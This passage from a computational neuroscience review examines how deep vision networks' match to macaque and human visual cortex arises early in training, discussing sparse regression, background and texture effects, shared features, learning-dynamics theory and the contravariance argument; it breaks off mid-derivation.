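They tested the answers more thoroughly in a related experiment. Instead of changing ViT-S's IT score, they made its internal responses as different from the original's as possible while holding its outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places. They then tested the network on ImageNet and three variants of it, including artistic renditions and sketches. Accuracy on standard ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. The steered networks got mostly the same images right and wrong as the original, about as consistently as copies that had repeated the last stage of training with a different random seed. Yet their internal responses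 were less similar to the original's, as measured by CKA, than an untrained network's were. This makes it plausible that the IT experiment also preserved most of what the networks do, but it doesn't test that directly.

Steering might have shifted the IT score by amplifying existing features, without adding or removing any. Brain-Score's regression first compresses a layer into 25 components, so the score depends partly on how prominent each feature is in the layer. Fitting a less restricted regression to more images could test this.

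In either case, a network's answers don't fully determine its IT score. The answers may still account for most of the score, because even the ViT-S that Huang and colleagues modified to lower its score reached 0.546. But their search covered only a limited region around the original weights, so a network with the same answers and a much lower score could exist. They also used brain data to find the extreme cases. Ordinary training doesn't use brain data this way, so two runs of the same network would probably differ much less.

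### Limiting how many units can predict a neuron

Part of a network's encoding score can come from its architecture alone, because an ordinary regression can predict well from thousands of random features. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) reduce this problem in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* by limiting how many of a network's units the regression can use for each neuron.

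They choose the units with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights:

$$\min_w \; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $y$ is one neuron's responses, $X$ contains the network's responses to the same images, and $w_j$ is the weight on unit $j$. Unlike ridge regression, the lasso sets many weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer units. After choosing the units, Yerxa and colleagues refit the prediction with ridge regression and tested it on new images. They repeated this with ten limits on the number of units per neuron, between 5 and 1,000.

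The recordings covered 102 neurons in macaque V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4. The V1 and V2 neurons had responded to textures and matching noise patterns, and the V4 neurons to photographs that the experimenters had turned into textures to varying degrees.

Trained and untrained versions of AlexNet generally differed most when the regression could use only a few units. In V1, the untrained network began to catch up with the label-trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units per neuron. The V1 recordings cover 450 images, so a regression with hundreds of units has nearly as many adjustable weights as images, or more. It can then build a useful prediction from features that individually have little in common with the neuron.

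The networks differed mainly in how well their few best units predicted a V2 neuron. Adding more units improved the predictions by about the same amount for every network. Training therefore seems to produce some individual units that resemble V2 neurons, while the many weaker units add roughly what an untrained network could.

This helps explain the high scores of untrained networks. V1 alignment may look almost independent of training when the regression can combine thousands of units, even though training has produced units that are much closer to V1 neurons. It would be useful to run the same test on the very wide untrained networks in the Kazemian experiment, which scored close to trained ones in IT. Yerxa and colleagues did not study IT, so we can't tell from their results how much training adds there.

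Limiting the number of units a regression can use also introduces a bias. Suppose a network represents the orientation of an edge through the combined activity of 200 units. A regression that can use only five will miss most of this information, although the network contains all of it. The method therefore favours networks whose individual units behave like individual neurons. This is a reasonable requirement for a model of the brain, but it is stricter than requiring the network to contain the right information.

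The features that training adds also don't have to help with classification. Yerxa and colleagues trained another version of AlexNet without labels, on short artificial videos made by moving and zooming within a photograph. Each stage learns to respond similarly to frames from the same video and differently to frames from different videos, without any error signal from later stages. This network predicted neurons in V1, V2 and V4 better than the version trained on labels, even when the regression could use only a few units. But when the researchers froze its first two stages and trained a classifier on top, it was substantially less accurate on ImageNet than the version trained on labels.

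### Backgrounds and textures

Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background*, tested whether the features that predict brain activity mostly carry information about objects or about the scenes around them. They placed objects from five categories, such as cats and fire hydrants, on a plain grey background or on an artificial pattern of low, medium or high complexity. Any object could appear on any background, so the background gave no clue to the category. They recorded EEG from 62 people categorising the objects, then used RSA to compare the recordings with four convolutional networks.

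They also made dissimilarity tables that each recorded a single distinction. One, which they call segmentation, separated images with a background from those without, and another separated the object categories. In the EEG, the background distinction appeared after about 87 milliseconds. The category distinction appeared after 110 milliseconds and had a much weaker effect.

The same distinction explained which network layers matched the EEG best. For each network, Loke and colleagues correlated the layers' match to the EEG with their match to each simple table:

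| Network | Match to background or no background | Match to category |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.99 | −0.62 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | −0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.64 | −0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.62 | −0.12 |

The layers that best separated images with a background from those without one also best matched the brain. Layers that separated the categories well tended to match the brain less well, although this relation was statistically reliable only for VGG-16. So the features that most helped to predict the EEG were mostly not the ones that separated the categories. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found that category information, measured separately from shape, peaked in the last layer of every convolutional network they tested.

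Loke and colleagues interpret the shared distinction between grey and patterned backgrounds as evidence that brains and networks both separate objects from their backgrounds. Their results also support the simpler explanation that both respond to differences in contrast. An image with a patterned background has more contrast over most of its area than one with a grey background, so a system could tell them apart without working out where the object ends. The untrained networks also told them apart, but showed almost no sensitivity to category or background complexity.

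In untrained networks, the difference between images with and without a background remained until the penultimate layer, but in trained networks it faded after the middle layers while category information grew. This suggests that discarding background information is part of how the networks solve the task, even though differences in background account for much of their match to the EEG.

Seijdel and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, found behavioural evidence for this. People and networks both recognised objects better on fitting backgrounds than on unsuitable ones. The background strongly influenced the answers of shallow networks but barely affected those of deeper ones. Training on objects without backgrounds mostly helped the shallow networks, which suggests the deeper ones had already learned to pick out the object. This is hard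 to reconcile with the finding by Linsley and colleagues that very accurate networks often relied on backgrounds. But the two groups used different networks and images, and depth is only one factor in a network's accuracy.

In ordinary photographs, the background can also help with the task, since a frisbee is more likely to appear on grass than on a kitchen table. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems in the presence of object-scene regularities* describes networks trained on arbitrary pairings of objects and backgrounds. These pairings strongly affected the features the networks learned. The EEG experiment therefore separated background from category cleanly partly because its backgrounds contained no clues to the category.

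Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) later tested the role of texture in natural photographs. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, they recorded EEG from 57 people who viewed 200 THINGS pictures, along with versions that preserved the textures but contained no recognisable objects. They used network responses to either the originals or the texture versions to predict the EEG responses to the originals. The originals gave only marginally better predictions, so most of what the networks predicted in these recordings didn't require a recognisable object in the picture.

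The researchers made the texture versions with VGG-19, a convolutional network closely related to one of the five they tested, so the images may preserve the kind of information that such networks extract. In EEG, a strong response to texture in early visual areas could also hide a weaker response to objects in IT.

### Features that many networks share

Recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex suggest a larger role for objects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compares 162 networks to find which features they share and whether these are the ones that predict the brain. It follows work by Chen and Bonner (2025), who found that features shared by many networks match human visual cortex better than features specific to one network.

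The researchers first measured how similar each network's penultimate-layer responses were for every pair of images in a set of 22,248 from THINGS. They broke each network's table of similarities down into 50 non-negative dimensions. One dimension might be high for all images of animals and close to zero for everything else. They then matched each dimension to its closest counterpart in every other network. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to these counterparts, corrected for chance.

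When the researchers split each network's dimensions into a more universal (shared) half and a more specific half, the universal half predicted IT recordings from two macaques significantly better. Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted IT better overall, with a correlation of 0.74 across networks.

These dimensions mostly concern kinds of object. When people looked at the images with the highest values on each dimension, they saw a shared meaning for 80% of the most universal dimensions, sometimes along with a shared appearance. They found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions. The more universal a dimension was, the more it tended to group images by category.

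This seems to contradict the importance of backgrounds and textures, but the studies used very different images. A feature can predict differences in brain activity only if it varies between the test images. Loke, Seijdel and colleagues used five categories, with large differences in background. The THINGS images cover far more kinds of object, so much of the variation between them comes from the objects. The THINGS brain recordings also come only from IT.

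Universal dimensions reflect object categories, but average universality had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy across 101 networks (−0.04). Nearly all of these networks can probably tell an animal from a tool, so this distinction helps them all but doesn't explain why some are more accurate than others. The most accurate networks differ from the rest in finer distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. This would also explain why networks trained on as few as eight broad classes can match the brain so well.

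It is less clear why networks share these dimensions. The task could require them, or standard training could favour them among many possible solutions. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They steered ViT-S towards a larger vision transformer, which raised the average similarity between the two networks' layers from 0.78 to 0.96. ViT-S still gave the same answers on 96% of the images used to hold its outputs fixed, so the task doesn't determine how similar two networks become.

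The shared dimensions also leave out part of what the brain represents. Jozwik and colleagues (2023) found that object parts and basic categories explain some of the activity in higher visual areas that networks fail to predict. *Characterizing universal object representations* also reports that further training on human similarity judgements increased universality in eight of nine networks and improved their predictions of IT. Ordinary training seems to leave out some of the broad object features that matter in higher visual areas, or to represent them too weakly. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) supports this, since the dimensions of a network trained to classify images were mainly visual, while those behind human judgements were mainly about meaning.

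### How far the two sets of features overlap

Whether the features that predict the brain also solve the task depends on what counts as solving it. The features that predict IT overlap considerably with those that help to tell categories apart, because the shared dimensions that best predict IT also group images by object. But there is little sign that brain-predicting features are the ones that make one network more accurate than another, since universality is unrelated to accuracy and DVC falls as accuracy rises.

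DVC gives the most direct estimate because it includes only information that separates categories. The average DVC between networks and monkeys is 0.29, about half the value between the two monkeys. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in common, which is about 8% for a network and a monkey and 32% for the two monkeys. By this measure, networks capture about a quarter of what the monkeys share in their image-by-image decisions. The estimate is rough because it comes from two animals and one layer per network, but it suggests a much smaller overlap than encoding scores do.

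Encoding scores and RSA are affected by anything that varies between images, so they can't isolate the overlap between the features that predict the brain and those that solve the task. In V1, V2 and V4, a less accurate network can predict neurons better than a more accurate one. Backgrounds and textures can account for most of the match between a network and EEG. For IT, the null-space experiment shows that the encoding score can change while the network's answers stay mostly the same, but it doesn't show how far the score could fall before the network stopped working.

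Nearly all of this evidence comes from finished networks, so it can't show whether the two sets of features become more different during training. Computing DVC and encoding scores for the same checkpoints would test this. If DVC peaked early and then fell while the encoding score stayed flat, the network would still have its brain-like features, but its outputs would depend more on other features.

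## Why alignment could arise before accuracy

Alignment might level off while accuracy keeps rising for several reasons. Networks may quickly learn features that depend more on the images and the architecture than on the task. They may also learn broad distinctions, which could account for most of the brain's response, before the fine ones that accuracy depends on. Alignment scores may also miss changes late in training. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from mathematical theory or from comparing networks with each other rather than with brains.

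### Networks that become similar within one epoch

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, studied when separately trained networks become similar to each other. They trained pairs of convolutional networks (two sizes of ResNet and two of VGG) on ImageNet for 80 epochs, starting each member of a pair from different random weights. They then gave both networks the same images and fitted a mapping from one network's responses to the other's. They used three kinds of mapping:

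| Mapping | What it can do | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Combine units in any weighted sum | The layers contain the same information |
| Procrustes | Only rotate or reflect the responses | The layers arrange the images in the same way |
| Permutation | Only pair units one to one | Individual units respond alike |

The score is the correlation between the mapped responses and the real ones.

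In the fully trained networks, Procrustes scores were nearly as high as those from linear regression, so the networks arranged the images in almost the same way. Permutation scores were lower but still well above chance. Early layers were more similar than deep ones by all three measures.

Kapoor and colleagues tracked the Procrustes score over the first ten epochs. Most of the similarity appeared in the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. In the earliest layers, similarity hardly changed, and in some it fell slightly, because these layers compute something close to a linear function of the image even before training. Similarity also appeared early in vision transformers and in a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo, a self-supervised method similar to SimCLR. In Pythia, a family of language models, similarity peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), although the models'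 predictions kept improving up to 300 billion.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the early similarity to shared image statistics, architecture and early training dynamics. Their result challenges the contravariance principle, the idea that hard tasks have few good solutions, so networks should become more alike as they approach one. If the small number of solutions were the main cause of the similarity, it should have kept rising with accuracy.

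The timing doesn't identify the cause, however. Architecture alone can't explain the similarity, because training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half. Labels could contribute, since the network learns from every label in ImageNet during the first epoch. The MoCo result shows that networks can become similar to brain activity without labels, but labels may still have an effect when they are used.

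The training task clearly affects similarity to the brain too. The network that Cichy and colleagues trained on random labels and those that Mehta and Bonner trained on pixel-based classes all learned from ordinary photographs but matched the brain relatively poorly, so the images and the architecture were not enough for a good match.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the fully trained networks on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with inverted colours or added noise. Early layers were about as similar as on ordinary photographs, but deep layers were less similar, especially on the image sets that the networks classified less accurately. Ordinary photographs may therefore make deep layers look more alike than they are, and most brain recordings use ordinary photographs or objects pasted onto them.

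The study's only brain analysis compared four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset with each other. The similarity between their brain responses fell from V1 to high-level ventral cortex, much as similarity between networks falls with depth. The researchers didn't compare any network with a brain, and two networks can become more alike without either becoming more brain-like.

### Early layers settle before deep ones

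Alignment with early visual areas could also level off first because the layers that match them stop changing first. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared each layer during training with its own final state. Layers near the input generally reached their final form first. Freezing layers one after another during training, starting from the input, saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

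Tousi, Kim and Mur (2024), in *Learning trajectories of deep neural networks during self-supervised visual representation learning*, found a similar order in networks trained without labels. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 for 200 epochs. After each epoch they made a table of dissimilarities between 96 images of objects, as in RSA, and correlated it with the table from the previous epoch. The first and last blocks both changed rapidly in the first few epochs and then stabilised, with the first block stabilising sooner.

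Tousi and colleagues see a parallel with the development of the visual system, but they didn't use brain recordings. Their measure also depends on the size of the training steps, so lowering the learning rate makes consecutive tables more similar even when the network still has much to learn.

There are several explanations for why shallow layers learn before deep ones. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes this order to flatter minima in the shallow layers, which make their gradients more stable. It also reports that these layers tend to learn the smoother, low-frequency parts of the target. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists other possibilities, such as shallow layers staying close to their starting weights.

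An early layer may therefore settle quickly because it has finished learning or because it has hardly learned anything. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, found evidence of the second case. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, about 3,000 of them after it could classify every training image correctly. Measured by CKA, its first layer stayed similar to its random starting state throughout. Late in training, the layer was more similar to that state than to the earlier checkpoints that did well on new images. This happened only in sufficiently wide networks, and the run was far longer than usual. Still, the result fits with the high V1 scores of untrained networks.

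If researchers compare V1 with an early layer and IT with a deep one, the order of layers can help explain why the network matches V1 early. It can't directly explain the order of half-times across brain areas in DINOv3, because Raugel and colleagues used the last layer for every area.

### Why a network learns strong patterns first

Learning theory suggests why even a single layer might match some brain responses sooner than others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the time course of learning in a deep linear network. This network multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another, with no other operation in between. It can compute only what a single table could, but having two changes how it learns.

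The same researchers give a simple example in a later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). A network receives the name of a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and has to produce its properties, such as "can move" or "has petals". The relation between items and properties splits into independent patterns called modes. One mode separates animals from plants, another separates the bird from the fish, and so on. Each mode has a strength $s$, which is larger if the mode accounts for more of the training data. (Mathematically, the strengths are the singular values of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs.)

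For one mode, let $a$ be its weight in the first table and $b$ its weight in the second. The network reproduces the mode with strength $m = ab$, and the correct strength is $s$. Training reduces the squared error $(s - ab)^2$ by small steps, which gives

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

Here $\tau$ sets the overall pace and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. By the product rule, $m$ changes at the rate $(a^2 + b^2)(s - m)/\tau$. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, so $a^2 + b^2 = 2m$ and

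$$\tau \frac{dm}{dt} = 2m\,(s - m)$$

Growth is slow at first because $m$ is tiny, fastest when $m$ is half of $s$, and slow again as $m$ approaches $s$. The result is an S-shaped curve. Starting from a small value $m_0$, its equation is

$$m(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/m_0}$$

and the mode reaches half its strength at

$$t_{\text{half}} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\left(\frac{s}{m_0} - 1\right)$$

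The logarithm changes slowly, so a mode's learning time is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. With only one table of weights, every mode would approach its final strength at the same relative pace. Adding a second table makes the network learn stronger modes first, because a small weight in one table slows learning in the other.

The proof assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the starting weights are small and suitably arranged, and that learning is slow. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found similar curves when the starting weights were small and random, and when a nonlinear network learned the same 32 items. They warn that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. Photographs are far from meeting the input assumptions, so the theory is only a rough guide to training on ImageNet.

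### A worked example with two modes

Suppose a network has to recognise dogs, cats, trucks and cars. A mode of strength 10 separates animals from vehicles, and a mode of strength 1 separates the larger kind in each pair (dogs and trucks) from the smaller. With $\tau = 1$ and $m_0 = 0.001$, the strong mode reaches half its strength at time 0.46 and the weak one at 3.45. The weak mode takes 7.5 times as long, not 10 times, because of the logarithm.

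Suppose also that 90% of the variance in the brain's responses follows the strong mode and 10% follows the weak one, and that the network explains each part in proportion to how much of that mode it has learned. To calculate accuracy, let the network's output for each distinction include random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image counts as correct only if the network gets both distinctions right.

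| Time | Strong mode learned | Weak mode learned | Neural variance explained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0% | 62% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 90% | 51% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 91% | 54% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 93% | 72% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 97% | 93% |
| 6 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Between times 1 and 4, accuracy rises by 42 points while explained variance rises by only 7. Most of what the network learns after time 1 concerns a distinction that has little effect on the brain's responses.

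The result depends on the 90/10 split. If each mode accounted for half of the neural variance, explained variance would be about 50% at time 1 and would then rise along with accuracy. The high alignment of networks trained on eight broad classes suggests that broad distinctions matter a lot in the brain. But *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that variance in cortical responses follows a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that people share these dimensions. So a few strong modes can't account for all of the variance.

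A power law would produce a gradual slowdown instead of a flat line. Suppose the variance of dimension $i$ is proportional to $1/i$ across 10,000 dimensions. The first 100 dimensions would contain 53% of the variance, and the first 1,000 would contain 76%. If the network learned the dimensions in that order, with strengths that also fell as $1/i$, each tenfold increase in training would add roughly the same amount of explained variance. That looks more like the slow rise that Shen and colleagues found in MixNet than the mostly flat or falling curves from Scholte and colleagues.

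The order of learning may also differ when networks train without labels. In the networks Tousi and colleagues studied, differences within a category and differences between categories emerged at the same time. These networks were trained to distinguish every photograph from the others, so differences between individual photographs may be stronger modes than they are in a task with labels.

### How faint features affect the encoding score

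The two-mode example leaves out the regression that produces an encoding score. A regression can amplify a weak feature, so a mode might help predict brain activity long before it affects the network's answers. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) work out how much a regression can recover from a limited number of images.

They divide a layer's responses into independent directions. Direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ in the network, and a share $c_i$ of the neural variance lies along it. After fitting on $p$ images, the prediction error is

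$$E(p) = \sum_i c_i\,E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{p\lambda_i}{\kappa}\right)^{-2}$$

Here $E_i$ is the fraction of the neural variance along direction $i$ that the regression fails to predict. The terms $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ depend on the number of images, the ridge penalty and all the $\lambda_i$. The smaller $\lambda_i$ is, the more images the regression needs to use direction $i$.

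In the deep linear network, the middle layer's variance along a mode is proportional to $m$. At time 1 in the example, the strong mode therefore has about 1,400 times the variance of the weak one, compared with ten times at the end. A regression fitted on few images would miss the weak mode until it had grown, and one fitted on more images would detect it sooner.

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 trained networks, using macaque recordings. It predicted the actual errors very well in V4 and IT ($R^2 = 0.97$) and nearly as well in V1 and V2 (0.90). Trained networks had lower errors than untrained ones, with the largest reductions in V2, V4 and IT and only a slight reduction in V1.

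To find out why training helped in IT, they combined the $\lambda_i$ of a trained ResNet-50 with the $c_i$ of an untrained one, and vice versa. The error was low whenever the $c_i$ came from the trained network, regardless of the $\lambda_i$. Training therefore helped mainly by making the network's prominent directions account for more of the variance in IT responses. This is compatible with the linear theory, because when a mode grows from one of the faintest to one of the most prominent, its share of the neural variance moves to the top of the list of $c_i$.

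They didn't test checkpoints. Tracking $c_i$ and $\lambda_i$ through training would show whether the prominent directions come to match the brain in the first epoch and whether later learning mostly changes the faint ones.

### Whether more dimensions make a better match

Alignment could also rise early because training quickly increases the number of dimensions a network uses. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured this number with the effective dimensionality:

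$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $n$ if the variance is spread equally over $n$ directions. In the two-mode example, it rises from 1.00 at time 1 to 1.20 at the end.

One study of 568 layers, mostly from ResNets, found that layers with higher effective dimensionality better predicted activity in macaque IT and human object-selective cortex. This relation also held when networks were compared at the same layer, and within untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks separately. It was weaker in most other areas and absent in macaque V1. Trained networks had higher effective dimensionality than untrained ones, but the study doesn't show when during training it rises.

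Canatar and colleagues dispute the relation between effective dimensionality and prediction error. When they used all of a layer's activations, the two were not well correlated in any brain area. They reproduced the relation in IT only after averaging each feature over the whole image, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done, and this averaging generally made the predictions worse.

Elmoznino and Bonner averaged because they wanted to measure the variety of features, not where in the image those features occur. Without averaging, they still found a relation, though a weaker one. They also caution against comparing effective dimensionality across very different architectures, in reply to a study by Conwell and colleagues that found no relation among varied trained networks. Canatar and colleagues also tested a varied set of 32 networks, so this variety might explain part of the disagreement.

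High-dimensional networks also give a regression more features to choose from, as very wide untrained networks do. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that, in theory, high-dimensional networks should generally predict neural activity better even if the brain's own responses are low-dimensional. The relation between dimensionality and prediction may therefore reflect the regression more than the brain, although they also found it with RSA.

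### Which steps have been proved or tested

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A deep linear network learns strong modes first | Proved under the assumptions above, and similar in one simulated nonlinear network |
| Separately trained networks become similar in the first epoch | Measured between networks only |
| Early layers settle before deep ones | Measured within networks only |
| Regression error depends on the $\lambda_i$ and $c_i$ | Derived with methods from statistical physics, and confirmed on macaque recordings for finished networks |
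| High-dimensional networks predict IT better | Tested on brain data, but disputed |
| Most neural variance lies on the modes that networks learn first | Not tested in any of these studies |

The last step would connect the learning theory to early brain alignment. Without it, the theory explains why a network learns some distinctions before others, but not why its match to the brain should level off.

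### Whether the scores miss late changes

The rival explanation is that networks keep becoming more brain-like, but the scores can't detect it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this could be true of their own measures, citing earlier work in which some similarity measures missed subtle changes that mattered for the task.

Deep layers do change late in training. In *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021), the learning rate fell sharply every 30 epochs, and each time the layers' responses changed abruptly, more so in deep layers than in shallow ones. Kapoor and colleagues followed similarity for only the first ten of 80 epochs, so they would have missed any such change later in the run.

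One of their checks, which compared the early checkpoints with a fully trained network, helps to interpret the plateau in brain alignment. Similarity to the trained network also rose sharply in the first epoch and then levelled off. An alignment curve could therefore flatten early even if the comparison target were a finished network instead of a brain, so a flat curve is weak evidence that late learning makes no difference to the match. The check doesn't show whether the remaining changes are small or the measure is insensitive to them.

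Scores can also show changes that aren't real. For example, the apparent loss of V1 alignment disappeared with smaller test images. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* reports a similar effect in macaque V1 and V2, where differences between learning rules shrank as the test images approached the training size. This check used only one random seed.

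Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for in existing or new checkpoints:

| Explanation | Predicted observation |
|---|---|
| Shared images and architecture | Networks trained on the same photographs show the same early rise in alignment whatever their task |
| Early layers settle first | With the layers chosen in advance, the scores of early layers flatten before those of deep layers |
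| Strong modes first | Alignment on fine distinctions rises late, along with accuracy, while overall alignment stays nearly flat even with very precise measurement |
| Rising dimensionality | Effective dimensionality and alignment level off at the same checkpoint |
| Scores miss late changes | More images, more repetitions or a more sensitive measure reveal a late rise in overall alignment |

Results from networks trained on random labels and pixel-based classes already count against the simplest form of the first prediction. The third and fifth are the hardest to tell apart because a better measure would reveal more fine detail in either case, but they differ in how large the late rise should be. If strong modes are the reason, it should remain small however good the recordings become, because fine distinctions account for little of the brain's response. The macaque recordings of THINGS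 pictures would be good data for a first test because they have a high noise ceiling and the pictures include many closely related kinds of object.

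## What early alignment implies for networks as brain models

Task-optimised models appeal to neuroscientists because they offer an explanation for why the visual cortex responds as it does, namely that the brain also has to recognise objects. Early alignment puts this explanation in doubt. If a network matches the brain about as well when it is bad at the task as when it is good at it, the match may not come from skill at the task.

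Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A network reaches most of its alignment with the brain early in training.
2. At that point it is still far from its final accuracy.
3. What it learns afterwards therefore adds little to the match.
4. The match is therefore no evidence that the network and the brain recognise objects in the same way.

Scholte and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they suggest that networks and brains may both learn the basic statistical structure of the world but then solve object recognition differently.

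### Whether alignment is early and accuracy late

Only some networks become similar to brain activity early in training. ResNet-50 does, except in its third block, but vision transformers trained on labels take longer, and DINOv3 needed at least 80 million images to reach half of its final encoding score. The argument from early alignment therefore applies to particular networks, mostly convolutional ones, rather than to task-optimised models in general.

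A network that gains most of its alignment early in training may still be far from a complete match to the brain, because "most" is relative to the highest alignment that network ever reaches. In Gokce and Schrimpf's networks, neural alignment levelled off at a correlation of about 0.48, which is less than a quarter of the explainable variance. We can't infer anything about the remaining variance from how early the networks came to explain this part. Explaining the rest could still depend on skills that these networks never acquire.

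After an epoch or two, accuracy is still clearly below its final level, but it understates what a network has learned. A network that always narrowed a photograph down to the right ten categories, such as ten breeds of terrier, and then guessed would be right only 10% of the time. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely categories takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits of information, and picking one of the remaining ten takes about 3.3, so this network would already have two thirds of the information it needs.

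Defenders of task-optimised models can argue that a network has learned most of object recognition early in training, and that ImageNet accuracy mainly tests the rest. Networks trained on eight broad classes support this argument, because they matched high-level visual cortex without learning fine distinctions. But the argument doesn't work for V1 or the earliest EEG responses, where much of the match exists before training.

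### Whether later learning adds nothing

If an alignment curve is flat, the network's overall match to brain activity hasn't changed, but the features that produce the match may have. Suppose a network explains 20% of the variance in a brain area's activity after one epoch, mainly through contrast and texture, and 20% after 90 epochs, mainly through object shape. The curve would be flat even though later training produced most of the final match.

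Researchers could check this by fitting one regression to the features of both checkpoints together. The late checkpoint's own contribution is then

$$U_{\text{late}} = R^2_{\text{early + late}} - R^2_{\text{early}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained on new images. If the two checkpoints together explain 21%, the late one adds a single percentage point, and both probably match the brain through the same features. If they explain 35%, it adds 15 points. Scholte and colleagues and Shen and colleagues report only the score of each checkpoint by itself, so their curves can't distinguish these cases.

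Training can certainly change which properties a network shares with the brain. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested networks for well-known effects from psychology and neuroscience. One is the Thatcher effect: turning the eyes and mouth of a face upside down makes the face look grotesque, but people barely notice the change if the whole face is upside down. If $d$ is the distance between a network's responses to the normal and altered faces, the effect can be measured as

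$$T = \frac{d_{\text{upright}} - d_{\text{inverted}}}{d_{\text{upright}} + d_{\text{inverted}}}$$

which is positive if the alteration matters more in upright faces. The convolutional network VGG-16 showed no such effect with random weights. After training on objects it showed the effect in some of its later layers, though not in the last two, and a version trained on faces showed it strongly.

The untrained VGG-16 already showed another effect found in macaque IT, where neurons that respond to only a few shapes also tend to respond to only a few textures. Even after training, the network lacked several effects found in human vision, including some involving three-dimensional shape and objects partly hidden behind others.

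Jacob and colleagues tested no intermediate checkpoints, so the effects that depend on training could appear at any point during training. Running the same tests throughout training would show whether a network develops new brain-like properties while its overall score stays flat.

### Whether the match is evidence of a shared solution

A match between a network and the brain is evidence that they recognise objects in the same way only if the match would be less likely if they did so differently. Cao and Yamins (2021) accept this standard in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, where they defend task-optimised models. They argue that it would be a kind of miracle for a model with the wrong task and the wrong architecture to predict how neurons in V1, V4 and IT respond to new images. They compare this to the discovery of the structure of DNA, where the X-ray photographs were good evidence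 for Watson and Crick's model because a very different molecule would probably have produced a different pattern.

This defence requires wrong models to predict neurons less well than correct ones. Cao and Yamins list several that did significantly worse than the appropriate layer of a trained network, including untrained and shallower networks, layers that correspond to other brain areas, neurons from other brain areas, and an ideal observer that knows the categories.

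Their list of controls doesn't include an early checkpoint, which is much harder to beat. After one epoch, a ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the finished network and has trained on the same photographs, but it still misclassifies many more of them. If it predicts a brain area as well as the finished network does, then the prediction doesn't require accurate recognition and can't be evidence of how the brain achieves accurate recognition.

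Even so, the argument's conclusion is too strong. The match can still be evidence that brains and networks share the early part of a solution, such as features for edges, textures and broad kinds of object. But it can't support the claim that they use these features in the same way to reach an answer. More direct evidence weighs against that claim. Networks agree with monkeys' image-by-image decisions only about half as well as two monkeys agree with each other, and Huang and colleagues shifted one network's IT score by 0.10 while its answers stayed nearly the same.

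### Whether hard tasks leave few solutions

Yamins and DiCarlo called the task-optimised approach "goal-driven" modelling in 2016. Cao and Yamins use the contravariance principle to explain why it should work. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A network and a brain that can both do the harder task are therefore more likely to be similar.

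Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned a version of this principle into theorems about pairs of networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's responses into the other's. Strong alignment means that individual units correspond one to one, apart from their scale. Their measure of a task's difficulty is $m(\varepsilon)$, the smallest number of a layer's units that a network must really use to bring its error down to $\varepsilon$. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, and the first layer has $d$ units, then

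$$\text{share of units that correspond} \;\ge\; \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

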